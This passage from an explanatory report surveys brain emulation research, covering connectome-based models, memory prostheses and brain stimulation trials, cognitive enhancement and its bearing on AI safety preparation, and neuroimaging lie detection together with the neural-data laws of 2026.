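The model is still useful for experiments that the animal can no longer take part in. Ding and colleagues showed it 250 new clips to estimate which of the MICrONS neurons responded alike. When they tested this approach in other, living mice, the model's estimates were more accurate than those from direct recordings of only six clips, each shown ten times.

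### Silencing every cell in turn

Researchers usually need a specially bred line of flies for each type of neuron they want to silence in a live animal, but they can silence any neuron in a model by changing one line of code. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in their fly brain model and silenced the 200 most active neurons one at a time. They repeated this at eight strengths of stimulation, for a total of 1,600 conditions. They counted a neuron as necessary if silencing it reduced the firing of MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, by at least a fifth at any strength.

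They also activated each of the 200 neurons on its own and found 47 that responded to sugar and could make MN9 fire. Of these, 14 were also necessary. Silencing a single neuron usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, probably because a strong signal can reach MN9 by several routes.

These predictions need checking in live flies. Earlier experiments had found five cell types that a fly needs in order to respond normally to sugar. The model identified three of them, predicted too small an effect for a fourth and missed the fifth. It would still be useful for choosing which neurons to test first.

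Combinations of neuron types are even harder to test in animals. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) studied 23 types of visual neuron in male flies courting females. There are about 8.4 million ways to silence one or more of them, and testing each in a dozen courtship sessions would take about 100 million sessions.

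Cowley and colleagues instead silenced one cell type at a time in live males and recorded how they chased and sang. They then trained an artificial network with one unit for each cell type. For data from a male with a silenced type, they set the matching unit to zero, so the network had to learn what each type contributed to behaviour. Afterwards they could switch off any combination of units. The network's results suggested that courtship relies on many cell types together, including some that researchers had linked to other behaviours.

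To check the network, Cowley and colleagues recorded five of the cell types in live flies. The matching units predicted about 35 percent of the variation in activity that a model could explain. This is impressive for a network trained only on behaviour, but it leaves most of that variation unpredicted. The network's predictions about combinations of cell types remain hypotheses, since Cowley and colleagues list silencing combinations in real flies as a further test.

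### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large European programmes tried to build detailed brain simulations before anyone had maps like those from MICrONS. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to reconstruct a rodent brain digitally, and said in 2009 that a simulated human brain could be possible within ten years. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with roughly €1 billion planned over a decade. The project had spent about €600 million when it ended in 2023.

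In 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter objecting to the Human Brain Project's narrow focus, its management and its decision to drop cognitive neuroscience from its core programme. Over 800 people eventually signed it. Critics also thought a huge simulation was premature. Nobody had measured most of the brain's wiring or knew how synapses changed, so the modellers would have to guess many values, and a realistic-looking result wouldn't show that they had guessed correctly.

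A mediation committee supported many of the complaints in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and focused more on shared tools. It produced detailed brain atlases and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and modelling, but not the simulated human brain Markram had described. Schons concludes that the tools and data were useful, but that several of the project's original goals were harder to reach than expected.

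Blue Brain's model of rat cortex allows experiments that would be impossible in a rat. *A connectome manipulation framework for the systematic and reproducible study of structure–function relationships through simulations* describes software for rewiring the model. The original wiring did not depend on the type of target cell, but real VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cell, prefer to connect to other inhibitory cells. The researchers therefore removed 96.5 percent of the potential synapses from the model's VIP neurons onto non-inhibitory cells, which reproduced a trend in the MICrONS data.

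Blue Brain scientists have also studied real cortical wiring. In *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (2024), Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues analysed the MICrONS map and found that excitatory connections formed large, non-random patterns in which signals mostly flowed forward.

The record supports the critics on timing, because the simulations needed measurements that didn't exist yet and that more spending on computers couldn't supply. But the record doesn't show that large programmes are a mistake in general, because MICrONS was also large and met a much more specific goal. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) notes that funding for big collaborations has grown over the past 10 to 15 years, and that not everyone thinks the change is productive.

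### Would a perfect copy explain anything?

Suppose a laboratory had a perfect emulation of a mouse that froze when a shadow passed overhead. A sceptic would say that the emulation didn't explain the behaviour, because nobody understood why the program froze either. An explanation should be simpler than the thing it explains, and a perfect copy is just as complicated. Even the much simpler model of mouse vision is hard to interpret, and Ding and colleagues say they treat it as a black box.

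Supporters reply that brains are hard to explain largely because researchers can see and control so little of them. In an emulation, they could record every variable, replay the same moment repeatedly, and silence any neuron and then restore it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that many scientists want a faithful model so they can study, under controlled conditions, how circuits produce perception, memory and decisions.

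In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether complete access to a system is enough to understand it. They used a simulation of an old computer chip that could run three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. They could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors and remove each one in turn. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but they do basic jobs that the game happens to need and aren't specific to it. Standard neuroscience methods found structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip worked, which engineers already knew.

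This is good evidence that access alone isn't enough. It also shows one way a perfect copy can help, since Jonas and Kording needed a system they could inspect completely to discover that the methods failed. Neuroscientists could use an emulation to develop better methods before trying them on brains.

Researchers can also search for a smaller model that makes the same predictions. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* starts with a network that predicts how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to photographs. The paper reduces the network to two layers, then builds small separate models for individual neurons, with little loss of accuracy. These models are much easier to study. Shiu and colleagues similarly narrowed a whole fly brain down to a few dozen candidates for a feeding circuit.

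A copy therefore wouldn't be an explanation, but it could make proposed explanations far easier to test. This works only if the copy is accurate; otherwise, researchers might spend years trying to explain a modelling error.

### How far is this from treating patients?

Most claims about the medical value of emulation are still hopes. The Allen Institute suggests that a digital brain could help scientists understand Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and test whether new drugs are safe and effective. Clay Reid, a leader of MICrONS, told The Transmitter that drugs aimed at particular groups of inhibitory neurons might turn specific circuits up or down. The MICrONS map could help researchers choose those groups, but they would still have to find a molecule that affects only those neurons, get it into the brain and show that it helps patients.

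A virtual drug trial would need much more than a wiring diagram. Most drugs act on receptors or other proteins, which electron microscope maps like MICrONS mostly don't show. Many psychiatric drugs take weeks to work, so the model would also need accurate rules for slow changes in the brain. And a brain model couldn't reveal that a drug damages the liver. Schons compares brain models to aircraft simulations, which haven't replaced wind tunnels. He expects brain models to help researchers decide which neurons or brain areas to target, and this seems much more realistic than replacing clinical trials.

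The brain models closest to clinical use are far less detailed than an emulation. When drugs don't control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to stop the seizures by removing the tissue where they start. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille, part of the Human Brain Project, developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help find that tissue. It uses the patient's brain scans to build a network in which each node is a whole brain region, then adjusts the network until it reproduces the patient's recorded seizures.

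In 2023 the group reported a test on the records of 53 patients. Doctors had also identified about 60 percent of the regions that the model marked as sources of seizures. Among the 25 patients who had undergone surgery, the model marked far fewer regions outside the removed tissue in those whose seizures had stopped than in those whose seizures continued. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that using the model improves surgery. The group planned a trial with 356 patients to test that.

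Each region in the epilepsy model represents a huge number of neurons, so the model's success would provide little evidence about whether emulation is feasible. It might even weaken the medical case for emulation, if doctors can get what they need from models that leave out individual cells.

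## Could emulation research enhance human cognition?

Cognitive enhancement would make a healthy person better at remembering, reasoning or paying attention, whereas surgeons who use a brain model to stop seizures are restoring something a patient has lost. Emulation research could contribute to enhancement in three ways. Better brain models might help scientists find drugs or patterns of electrical stimulation that improve thinking. A model of one circuit might run in an implant that assists or replaces that circuit. And if someone built a human emulation, programmers could change it directly. Researchers have already tested stimulation and model-driven implants in people, mostly to improve memory.

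### A memory prosthesis

The hippocampus helps turn new experiences into lasting memories, a process in which signals pass from a part called CA3 to a neighbouring part called CA1. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes a device that would bypass damage by recording signals on one side of it and delivering suitable ones on the other. Unlike a cochlear implant or a robotic arm, which connects the brain to the outside world, a memory prosthesis has brain tissue at both ends, so it must translate one pattern of spikes into another.

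*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song et al., 2018) tested such a system in epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded neurons in CA3 and CA1 while each patient memorised images. They used each patient's correct trials to fit a model that predicts CA1 activity from CA3 spikes. In a later session, the model calculated the pattern CA1 should produce, and electrodes delivered it to CA1 as small pulses of current while the patient studied a new image.

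Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes two memory tests with eight patients. In one, they saw an image, waited briefly and picked it out from four or five. Stimulation improved their scores by 37 percent. In the other, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their scores by 35 percent. These are relative gains, so a patient who normally recognised half the photographs would recognise about 68 percent with stimulation.

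The model simulates the circuit but does not emulate it, and it assists the hippocampus without replacing it. Because it learns from successful trials, it can help only patients who still form some memories.

### Do people with good memories benefit?

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reported on a larger group of 25 epilepsy patients, 24 of whom received stimulation. Some had the original model, some had a newer one that used a fixed pattern for each category of picture, and four had both. A third of the trials used the model's pattern, a third used no stimulation, and the rest used a control pattern that was either random or meant for another category. At least 15 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar the pictures looked.

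| Patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory, either model (12) | 61.9% correct | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal memory, either model (12) | 76.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Impaired memory, original model (5) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Normal memory, original model (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |

Roeder and colleagues conclude that stimulation works better in people with impaired memory, but the groups are too small to show which benefited more. Patients with impaired memory had more room to improve, and with the original model, stimulation eliminated about 40 percent of their errors, compared with 48 percent of the other patients' errors. The results for the fixed patterns also look better than they should, because the analysis left out pictures of buildings, for which those patterns had made memory worse.

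*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) examined the fixed patterns more closely in 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 paper, and added buildings as a category. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in 9 and worsened in 5. With patterns meant for a different category, it improved in 7 and worsened in 9.

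Among patients stimulated on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, and none of the four with intact memory did. However, each patient had only six or seven matched trials per category. Roeder and colleagues estimate that the study had about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination, so the lack of improvement in four people is weak evidence about whether stimulation can improve healthy memory.

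### Stimulating at the right moment

Another approach is to stimulate the brain when it seems unlikely to store a memory, without trying to reproduce a neural code. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, asked 25 epilepsy patients to study lists of 12 nouns, do some arithmetic and then recall the words. For each patient, they trained a classifier to estimate from brain activity how likely the patient was to remember a word later. If the estimate fell below 50 percent, the system stimulated the brain for half a second.

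Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by 15 percent compared with similar words on unstimulated lists. Stimulating other areas had no reliable effect. The classifier was only modestly accurate. Given a word that a patient later remembered and one they forgot, it would rate the remembered word as more likely to be recalled about 61 percent of the time.

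Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023), in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, studied 47 patients, 13 of whom had classifiers trained on scrambled data because of a labelling error. These 13 provided a useful control because they received stimulation at essentially random moments. Their memory didn't improve, but that of patients with working classifiers did, especially when the electrodes were close to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant brain regions.

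*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether people with good memories benefit. Among the 50 patients analyzed, well-timed stimulation raised recall by 12.4 percent on average. Patients who normally recalled less than about 30 percent of the words gained 21.5 percent, while the others gained only 2.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The others still had room to improve, since someone who recalls 40 percent of a list could recall many more words. Some of the difference may be a statistical artifact, because a patient who happened to do badly on the unstimulated lists would seem to benefit more. But the pattern didn't appear in patients who received randomly timed stimulation.

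The way brain stimulation works may limit how much it can enhance cognition. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* describes work in which stimulation improved recall when the brain was in a poor state for learning and reduced it when the brain was in a good one. Stimulation that works this way helps people less if their brains are rarely in a poor state for learning.

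### From patients to healthy people

In 2026, brain-computer interfaces and related implants mostly help patients do things that healthy people can do. In trials, people with paralysis use them to move a cursor or a robotic arm, or to turn attempted speech into words. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an implant that detects the start of a seizure and responds with stimulation typically reduces seizures by 40 to 60 percent.

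Memory implants are at a much earlier stage, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current approaches largely exploratory. Stanford Medicine (2023) reported that deep brain stimulation restored some lost cognitive ability in five people with old brain injuries. *Traumatic Brain Injury and Neuromodulation Techniques in Rehabilitation* describes a study by Michael Kahana and colleagues in which closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 19 percent in people with brain injuries. But Mo and colleagues also cite a trial that failed on its main measure. It tested stimulation of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. They warn that others have read too much into small trials.

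Kahana now runs Nia Therapeutics, which is developing a memory implant. *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light* (Law, 2026) reported in March that US regulators had given the device a designation that speeds up review. Medical Device Network says the company had tested the implant in three sheep and planned to apply later in the year to begin a human study.

Success in patients is weak evidence that a technology would enhance healthy people, even when the effect is large. A thought-controlled cursor greatly helps someone who can't move their hands, but most people can already use a mouse. The memory trials also used patients who needed electrodes anyway, whereas a healthy person would have to accept brain surgery, with its risks of bleeding and infection, for a benefit that taking notes might provide. Remembering more words from a list also doesn't necessarily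 mean reasoning better.

Some evidence suggests that brain stimulation without surgery can help healthy people. *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of magnetic stimulation through the scalp in patients and healthy volunteers. Stimulation improved memory for events but not other mental abilities.

### Which advances need emulation research?

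None of these methods needed a connectome. The temporal cortex system uses a simple statistical classifier, and the hippocampal prosthesis was based on more than 20 years of animal research on memory codes. Zhang and colleagues found that stimulation worked better at sites with strong connections to regions used in verbal memory, but they estimated those connections from ordinary brain scans of healthy volunteers.

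Emulation research could help more with choosing stimulation patterns. A patient can complete only 100 or so memory trials in a session, which is why the 2024 study had so little statistical power. With an accurate model of the hippocampus, researchers could try thousands of patterns on the model and test only the best few in people. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that the Stanford neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky makes a similar argument about retinal implants. The retina contains many types of cell that send different signals to the brain, and he thinks engineers must understand them better to restore vision well.

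An implant that replaced a whole hippocampus would depend on emulation research much more, because it would have to learn as the original did. Better models of plasticity might also lead to memory drugs. Mo and colleagues say no drug has yet been shown to restore lost memory, so even a modest advance would matter to patients. A drug that helped them might not improve a healthy person's memory.

### Changing an emulation

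Once a human emulation existed, the simplest enhancement would be to run it on a faster computer, so that the emulated person had the same thoughts in less time. This assumes that the emulation is accurate and that computers can run it fast enough. Today's largest simulations don't come close to that speed. Running faster would also make waiting feel longer. At 100 times human speed, a one-minute wait for a colleague's answer would feel like an hour and forty minutes.

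A more ambitious proposal is to edit the emulation in ways that no surgeon could edit a living brain. Programmers might add neurons, strengthen particular connections or adjust the simulated neurotransmitters, and restore a saved copy if something went wrong.

The main objection is that small chemical changes already alter personality and judgement. Alcohol makes people reckless, and dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease lead some patients to gamble compulsively. Since one neurotransmitter acts in many circuits, an edit meant to improve concentration could also change what the person cares about.

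Saved copies only partly answer this objection. Researchers might miss a slow change in judgement during a short test, and the edited person might like the change and refuse to go back. If emulations are conscious, each failed experiment could also harm someone. Safe editing therefore requires knowing what a change will do, but proponents of emulation hope to copy a brain without that knowledge. A team that succeeded by copying alone could run the mind faster but couldn't safely improve it.

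Values could also drift without editing. Rao summarises a talk by Maria Avramidou of Oxford, who argued that accurate emulations should start with human values but that their environment would affect which values lasted. For example, if emulations could copy themselves, those most inclined to do so would become more common.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* page presents brain-computer interfaces and emulation as possible ways for people to work with advanced AI or compete with it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers more broadly how general cognitive enhancement would affect AI development. Smarter people would probably advance technology faster, including AI, so dangerous systems could arrive sooner. But they would also make faster progress on controlling those systems.

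Bostrom thinks the benefit could outweigh the downside because people can't safely learn to control a superintelligent AI by trial and error. They have to foresee problems, and intelligence should be especially useful for that. He also distinguishes between state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which come from a particular transition. Faster progress could shorten people's exposure to a state risk such as an asteroid strike. Advanced AI is mainly a step risk, so reaching it sooner helps only if people are better prepared.

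Suppose enhancement makes AI development *a* times faster and safety preparation *b* times faster. The amount of preparation done by the time dangerous AI arrives changes by a factor of

b / a

If cognitive enhancement makes AI development 1.2 times as fast and preparation for AI 1.5 times as fast, people will have done 25 percent more preparation by the time the AI arrives. If preparation becomes only 1.1 times as fast, they will have done about 8 percent less. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be more preparation or less. AI development depends partly on chips and experiments, which smarter researchers can't speed up much, but preparation depends partly on laws and international agreements, which also take time.

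Bostrom's hopeful conclusion assumes that enhancement improves judgement as well as technical skill, benefits people outside AI companies too, and arrives before dangerous AI does. Rao calls brain-computer interfaces and other enhancement of living brains an expensive, slow and high-risk way to make AI safer. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, an implant that had been tested only in sheep as of March 2026 is unlikely to improve many people's foresight in time.

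## Could emulation research make lies detectable?

A memory implant has to read brain activity before it can improve it, and better reading might also reveal whether somebody is lying. Researchers have looked for signs of deception in brain scans for more than twenty years, but the signs they have found are mental effort and recognition, which honest people also show.

### What the tests measure

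*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a 2024 review, describes two ways to use functional MRI (fMRI), a scan that tracks blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are active. One compares a person's brain activity when lying and when telling the truth. The theory is that the truth comes to mind first, so a liar has to make an effort to suppress it. In the other, examiners show the person something, such as a photograph of a crime scene, and look for signs of familiarity in the person's brain activity.

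Effort is a poor marker of lying. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* cites meta-analyses linking deception to brain regions that also handle self-control, emotion and reward. A frightened but honest suspect could use the same regions, and a practised liar might use them less. *Deception research today* describes an experiment in which the gap in response time between lies and truths shrank when people lied more often. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, even similar brain-imaging experiments didn't fully replicate each other, though most found extra activity in the prefrontal cortex.

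The concealed information test looks only for recognition. Suppose a thief stole a necklace and the police kept that detail secret. An examiner shows a suspect a necklace, a watch, a bracelet and other jewellery. The thief should respond more strongly to the necklace, but an innocent person has no reason to. With five items, an innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of responding most strongly to the right one. The chance of doing so on six separate questions is

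(1/5)⁶ = 1/15,625

Examiners don't demand a perfect score, so real error rates are higher. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis in which the tests identified 83 percent of people who had the hidden knowledge and wrongly flagged 4 percent of those who didn't. The police also need details that only the culprit would know, because a witness would recognise the necklace too, and so would anyone a detective had told about it.

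The test doesn't need a brain scan. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* reports that in laboratory studies, skin conductance, which rises with sweating, differed by 1.55 standard deviations between people with the knowledge and people without it. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person with the knowledge would outscore one without it about 86 percent of the time. Japanese police have used such sensors for decades. A scanner costing millions of dollars would have to do much better to be worth using.

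Another version measures the P300, an electrical brain response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare and meaningful event. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* describes a design in which the crime-related item makes up about 15 percent of what the suspect sees. Lawrence Farwell, who developed a version called brain fingerprinting, reported 100 percent accuracy in his own studies. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) call his account misleading in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*.

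### How people can beat the scanner

In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested whether people could defeat an fMRI version of the concealed information test. Participants saw a series of dates and hid that one was their birthday. The researchers detected the deception in every participant from activity in the prefrontal cortex. After they taught the participants to move a finger or toe imperceptibly when certain other dates appeared, accuracy fell to 33 percent.

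The trick works because the test compares one item with the rest, so a suspect who responds to the birthday only has to produce similar responses to other dates. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* describes a similar weakness in tests that compare lies with truths, which a suspect can exploit by doing mental arithmetic during the control questions.

Better test designs can make cheating harder. *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information* reports that countermeasures could defeat an older P300 test, but that a later one resisted several of them. Still, researchers can test only the tricks they think of, and a determined suspect might invent another.

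### Why a 90 percent accurate test can be wrong most of the time

Suppose 10 of 1,000 people lie in a security screening, and a test is right 90 percent of the time on both liars and truth-tellers. It flags 9 of the 10 liars and 99 of the 990 honest people. The share of flagged people who are lying is

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 0.08

About 92 percent of the people flagged are honest. This figure depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common lying is in the group. The table also shows results for the error rates from the concealed information meta-analysis, treating hidden knowledge as a lie, and for a case in which liars have learned countermeasures.

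| Test | Liars per 1,000 | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of those flagged who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Right 90% of the time | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Catches 83% of liars, flags 4% of others | 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| Catches 83% of liars, flags 4% of others | 500 | 415 | 20 | 95% |
| Catches 33% of liars, flags 10% of others | 10 | 3 | 99 | 3% |

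A test is therefore far more informative about a suspect whom other evidence already implicates than about a random employee. In the first example, at least half of the people flagged would be liars only if the test wrongly flagged no more than 9 of the 990 honest people, or 0.9 percent.

### United States v. Semrau

The first American appeal over fMRI lie detection in a criminal case concerned Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with billing for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. His lawyer arranged for Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold fMRI lie detection, to scan him. The first scan indicated that Semrau was truthful about the billing codes, and the second indicated that he was deceptive about a separate set of charges. Laken blamed fatigue and scanned him again, and the third scan indicated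 that he was truthful.

The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Stranch (2012) gave the appeal court's reasons for upholding the exclusion. Laken cited laboratory accuracies of 86 to 97 percent, though accuracy in one of his studies had fallen to 71 percent. His participants had mostly committed pretend crimes with little at stake, and nobody knew the error rate in real cases. They were also aged 18 to 50, while Semrau was 63. The scan gave a result for his answers as a whole, so it could have missed lies about the ones that mattered most. It could at best show what he believed in 2009, not what he had intended years earlier.

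Laken also testified that the method often labelled honest people as liars. In one study it recognised only 6 percent of truth-tellers, from which he concluded in his report that a "deceptive" result had just a 6 percent chance of being right. The statistician Peter Imrey told the court that this was a mathematical error. If the test flagged every liar and 94 percent of honest people, and half of those tested were lying, 52 percent of the people flagged would be liars, so a "deceptive" result would be almost worthless but wouldn't be evidence of honesty.

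The court also worried that a defendant could keep retaking the test. If a test catches a liar 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a liar who takes it three times has a 27 percent chance of passing at least once. Semrau's lawyer hadn't told the prosecution about the scans, so the defense could have kept quiet about a bad result.

In August 2012, a month before the Semrau decision, a Maryland judge refused to admit similar evidence in a murder trial. He found that scientists had not generally accepted the method, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*. Neither ruling is permanent, and Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes the Semrau court's remark that better technology might one day change the balance.

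### Decoding words and scenes

Brain decoding, which infers what a person perceives or silently says from recorded brain activity, has improved greatly since those cases. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder for continuous language. Each participant listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. A language model then generated sequences of words, and the decoder kept those that best matched the person's brain activity.

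The decoder got more than 90 percent of the words wrong, but as the researcher Andy Matuschak notes, that figure is misleading because the decoder is designed to capture the gist. When a storyteller said she didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away, the decoder produced a sentence about starting to scream and cry. It needed the participant's cooperation during both training and use. Decoders trained on other people did much worse, and participants could block decoding by concentrating on a different mental task.

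Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used fMRI scans of six people to generate descriptions of short videos they watched. Software predicted the meaning of a scene from brain activity, then repeatedly replaced words in a sentence until its meaning came close to the prediction. The descriptions were good enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time. When participants closed their eyes and recalled a video, accuracy reached nearly 40 percent for the best of them.

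Implants can recover exact words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with severely impaired speech who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three of them silently spoke sentences while a computer decoded the words in real time. The table gives the results.

| | Tang and colleagues | Horikawa | Kunz and colleagues |
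|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | fMRI | fMRI | Implanted electrodes |
| Content | Stories heard or imagined | Videos seen or recalled | Sentences spoken inwardly |
| Data from each person | 16 hours of training | 17 hours of scans, 12 of them for training | Up to an hour of inner speech, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech |
| Accuracy | Gist, with 92–94% of words wrong | About 50% for videos seen, from 100 choices | 14–33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary; 26–54% with 125,000 words |

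Kunz and colleagues also looked for thoughts that nobody had asked the participants to put into words. When two participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up rising numbers. But when participants thought freely about a favourite film quote or food, the output was mostly gibberish. The team also found ways to protect privacy, including a system that stays locked until the user thinks of a password. In tests with one person, it detected the password correctly almost 99 percent of the time.

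None of these decoders can distinguish true thoughts from false ones. If a suspect silently rehearsed a false alibi, a perfect inner-speech decoder would transcribe the alibi. Horikawa's method would describe a scene that someone pictured, whether they had witnessed it or made it up. He calls its output an interpretation, shaped partly by the language models and training captions. In court, jurors might mistake that interpretation for the suspect's own words because it reads fluently.

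Decoding without surgery is also still hard. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, a 2026 review, calls continuous decoding of inner speech from outside the skull an open challenge. But in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined electrical and magnetic recordings from 723 people and found that accuracy kept rising with more data.

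### What emulation research could add

Emulation researchers need to know how brains store experiences and turn plans into actions. That knowledge might help others find a measurable difference between remembering an event and imagining it, or between intending to keep a promise and intending to break it. This is speculative, since no existing model contains a person's memories. Sensors would also limit lie detection, because a better brain model can't recover details they didn't record. Horikawa's scans had voxels two millimetres wide, each covering more than half a million neurons at the brain's average density.

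Transferring a decoder from one person to another is less speculative. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted their decoder to new people using about an hour of scans, some of them made during silent films. Horikawa warns that such techniques could reduce the need for willing participants. But an unwilling person can still ruin an fMRI scan by moving their head. Emulation research might help with transfer by showing which features of brain organisation people share, but these advances have come from machine learning and ordinary scans.

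The most speculative possibility is to interrogate an emulated person. An interrogator could save the emulation's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and try a different approach. The emulated person wouldn't remember the earlier attempts, so they couldn't learn from them. The interrogator could also repeat a concealed information test thousands of times and measure every simulated neuron. If emulations are conscious, this could be extremely cruel.

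Searching an emulation's memory without questioning it would be harder. A complete record of someone's synapses has no index, so investigators would have to know how the brain encodes particular events. Even a perfect copy would keep the original's mistakes and false memories. A slightly inaccurate one might add its own, and it would be hard to tell the new errors from the old.

None of this would provide a routine lie test for living people, because a scan detailed enough for emulation destroys the brain and would kill the suspect. The police could in principle question a copy of someone who had died, but only if technicians had preserved the brain well and somebody could pay for the scan. People who had chosen emulation for other reasons would be the most exposed. Their copies would also know the secrets of friends and employers who had never agreed to a search.

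### Treaties, crime and dictatorship

With reliable lie detection, innocent defendants could clear themselves, and officials would find it harder to hide corruption. *Transformative trustbuilding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses better lie detection as a way to build trust. Governments that suspected each other of breaking a weapons treaty, for example, could question each other's scientists and generals.

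The same technology could make a dictatorship very hard to remove. Conspirators have to hide their plans from the ruler, often while working as his guards or officers. A ruler who could test all of them regularly would have much less to fear from a coup, and could choose a successor the same way.

A dictator could benefit even from a poor test. Suppose ten people are plotting a coup, and a test catches each plotter only 20 percent of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten pass is

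0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The test would catch at least one of them 89 percent of the time. It would probably also flag many loyal officers. A dictator could dismiss or torture everyone it flagged anyway, but a fair court couldn't convict anyone on such weak evidence.

Treaty inspectors could use the same arithmetic against a secret weapons programme with a large staff. But the government under inspection could train its scientists in countermeasures, limit who the inspectors could question, or send officials who knew nothing about the programme. A ruler testing his own guards has far more control over who takes the test and what happens if they refuse. A mediocre lie detector would therefore probably help dictators more than it helped inspectors. A very accurate one might help both, but citizens would benefit fully only if they could make their rulers take the test too.

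### Neural-data laws in late 2026

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a consumer headset.

Colorado passed the first American state law on neural data, which took effect in August 2024. It classes the data as sensitive, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that companies need express consent to collect it. But the law's definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, covers biological data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, "for identification purposes." A company that already knew who people were and scanned them to judge their honesty might argue that the law didn't apply.

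California added neural data to its consumer privacy law later in 2024. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information. Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026) notes that the existing rules remain, including people's right to limit how companies use such data. On 30 September he signed a law on workplace monitoring. According to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026), from January 2027 employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. The law makes an exception for safety and sets a maximum penalty of $500 per violation.

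Other states have followed. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists laws in Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, and CoastTV's *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware* reports another in Delaware, bringing the total to six states. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) says members of Congress have introduced federal bills on neural data, but none has become law.

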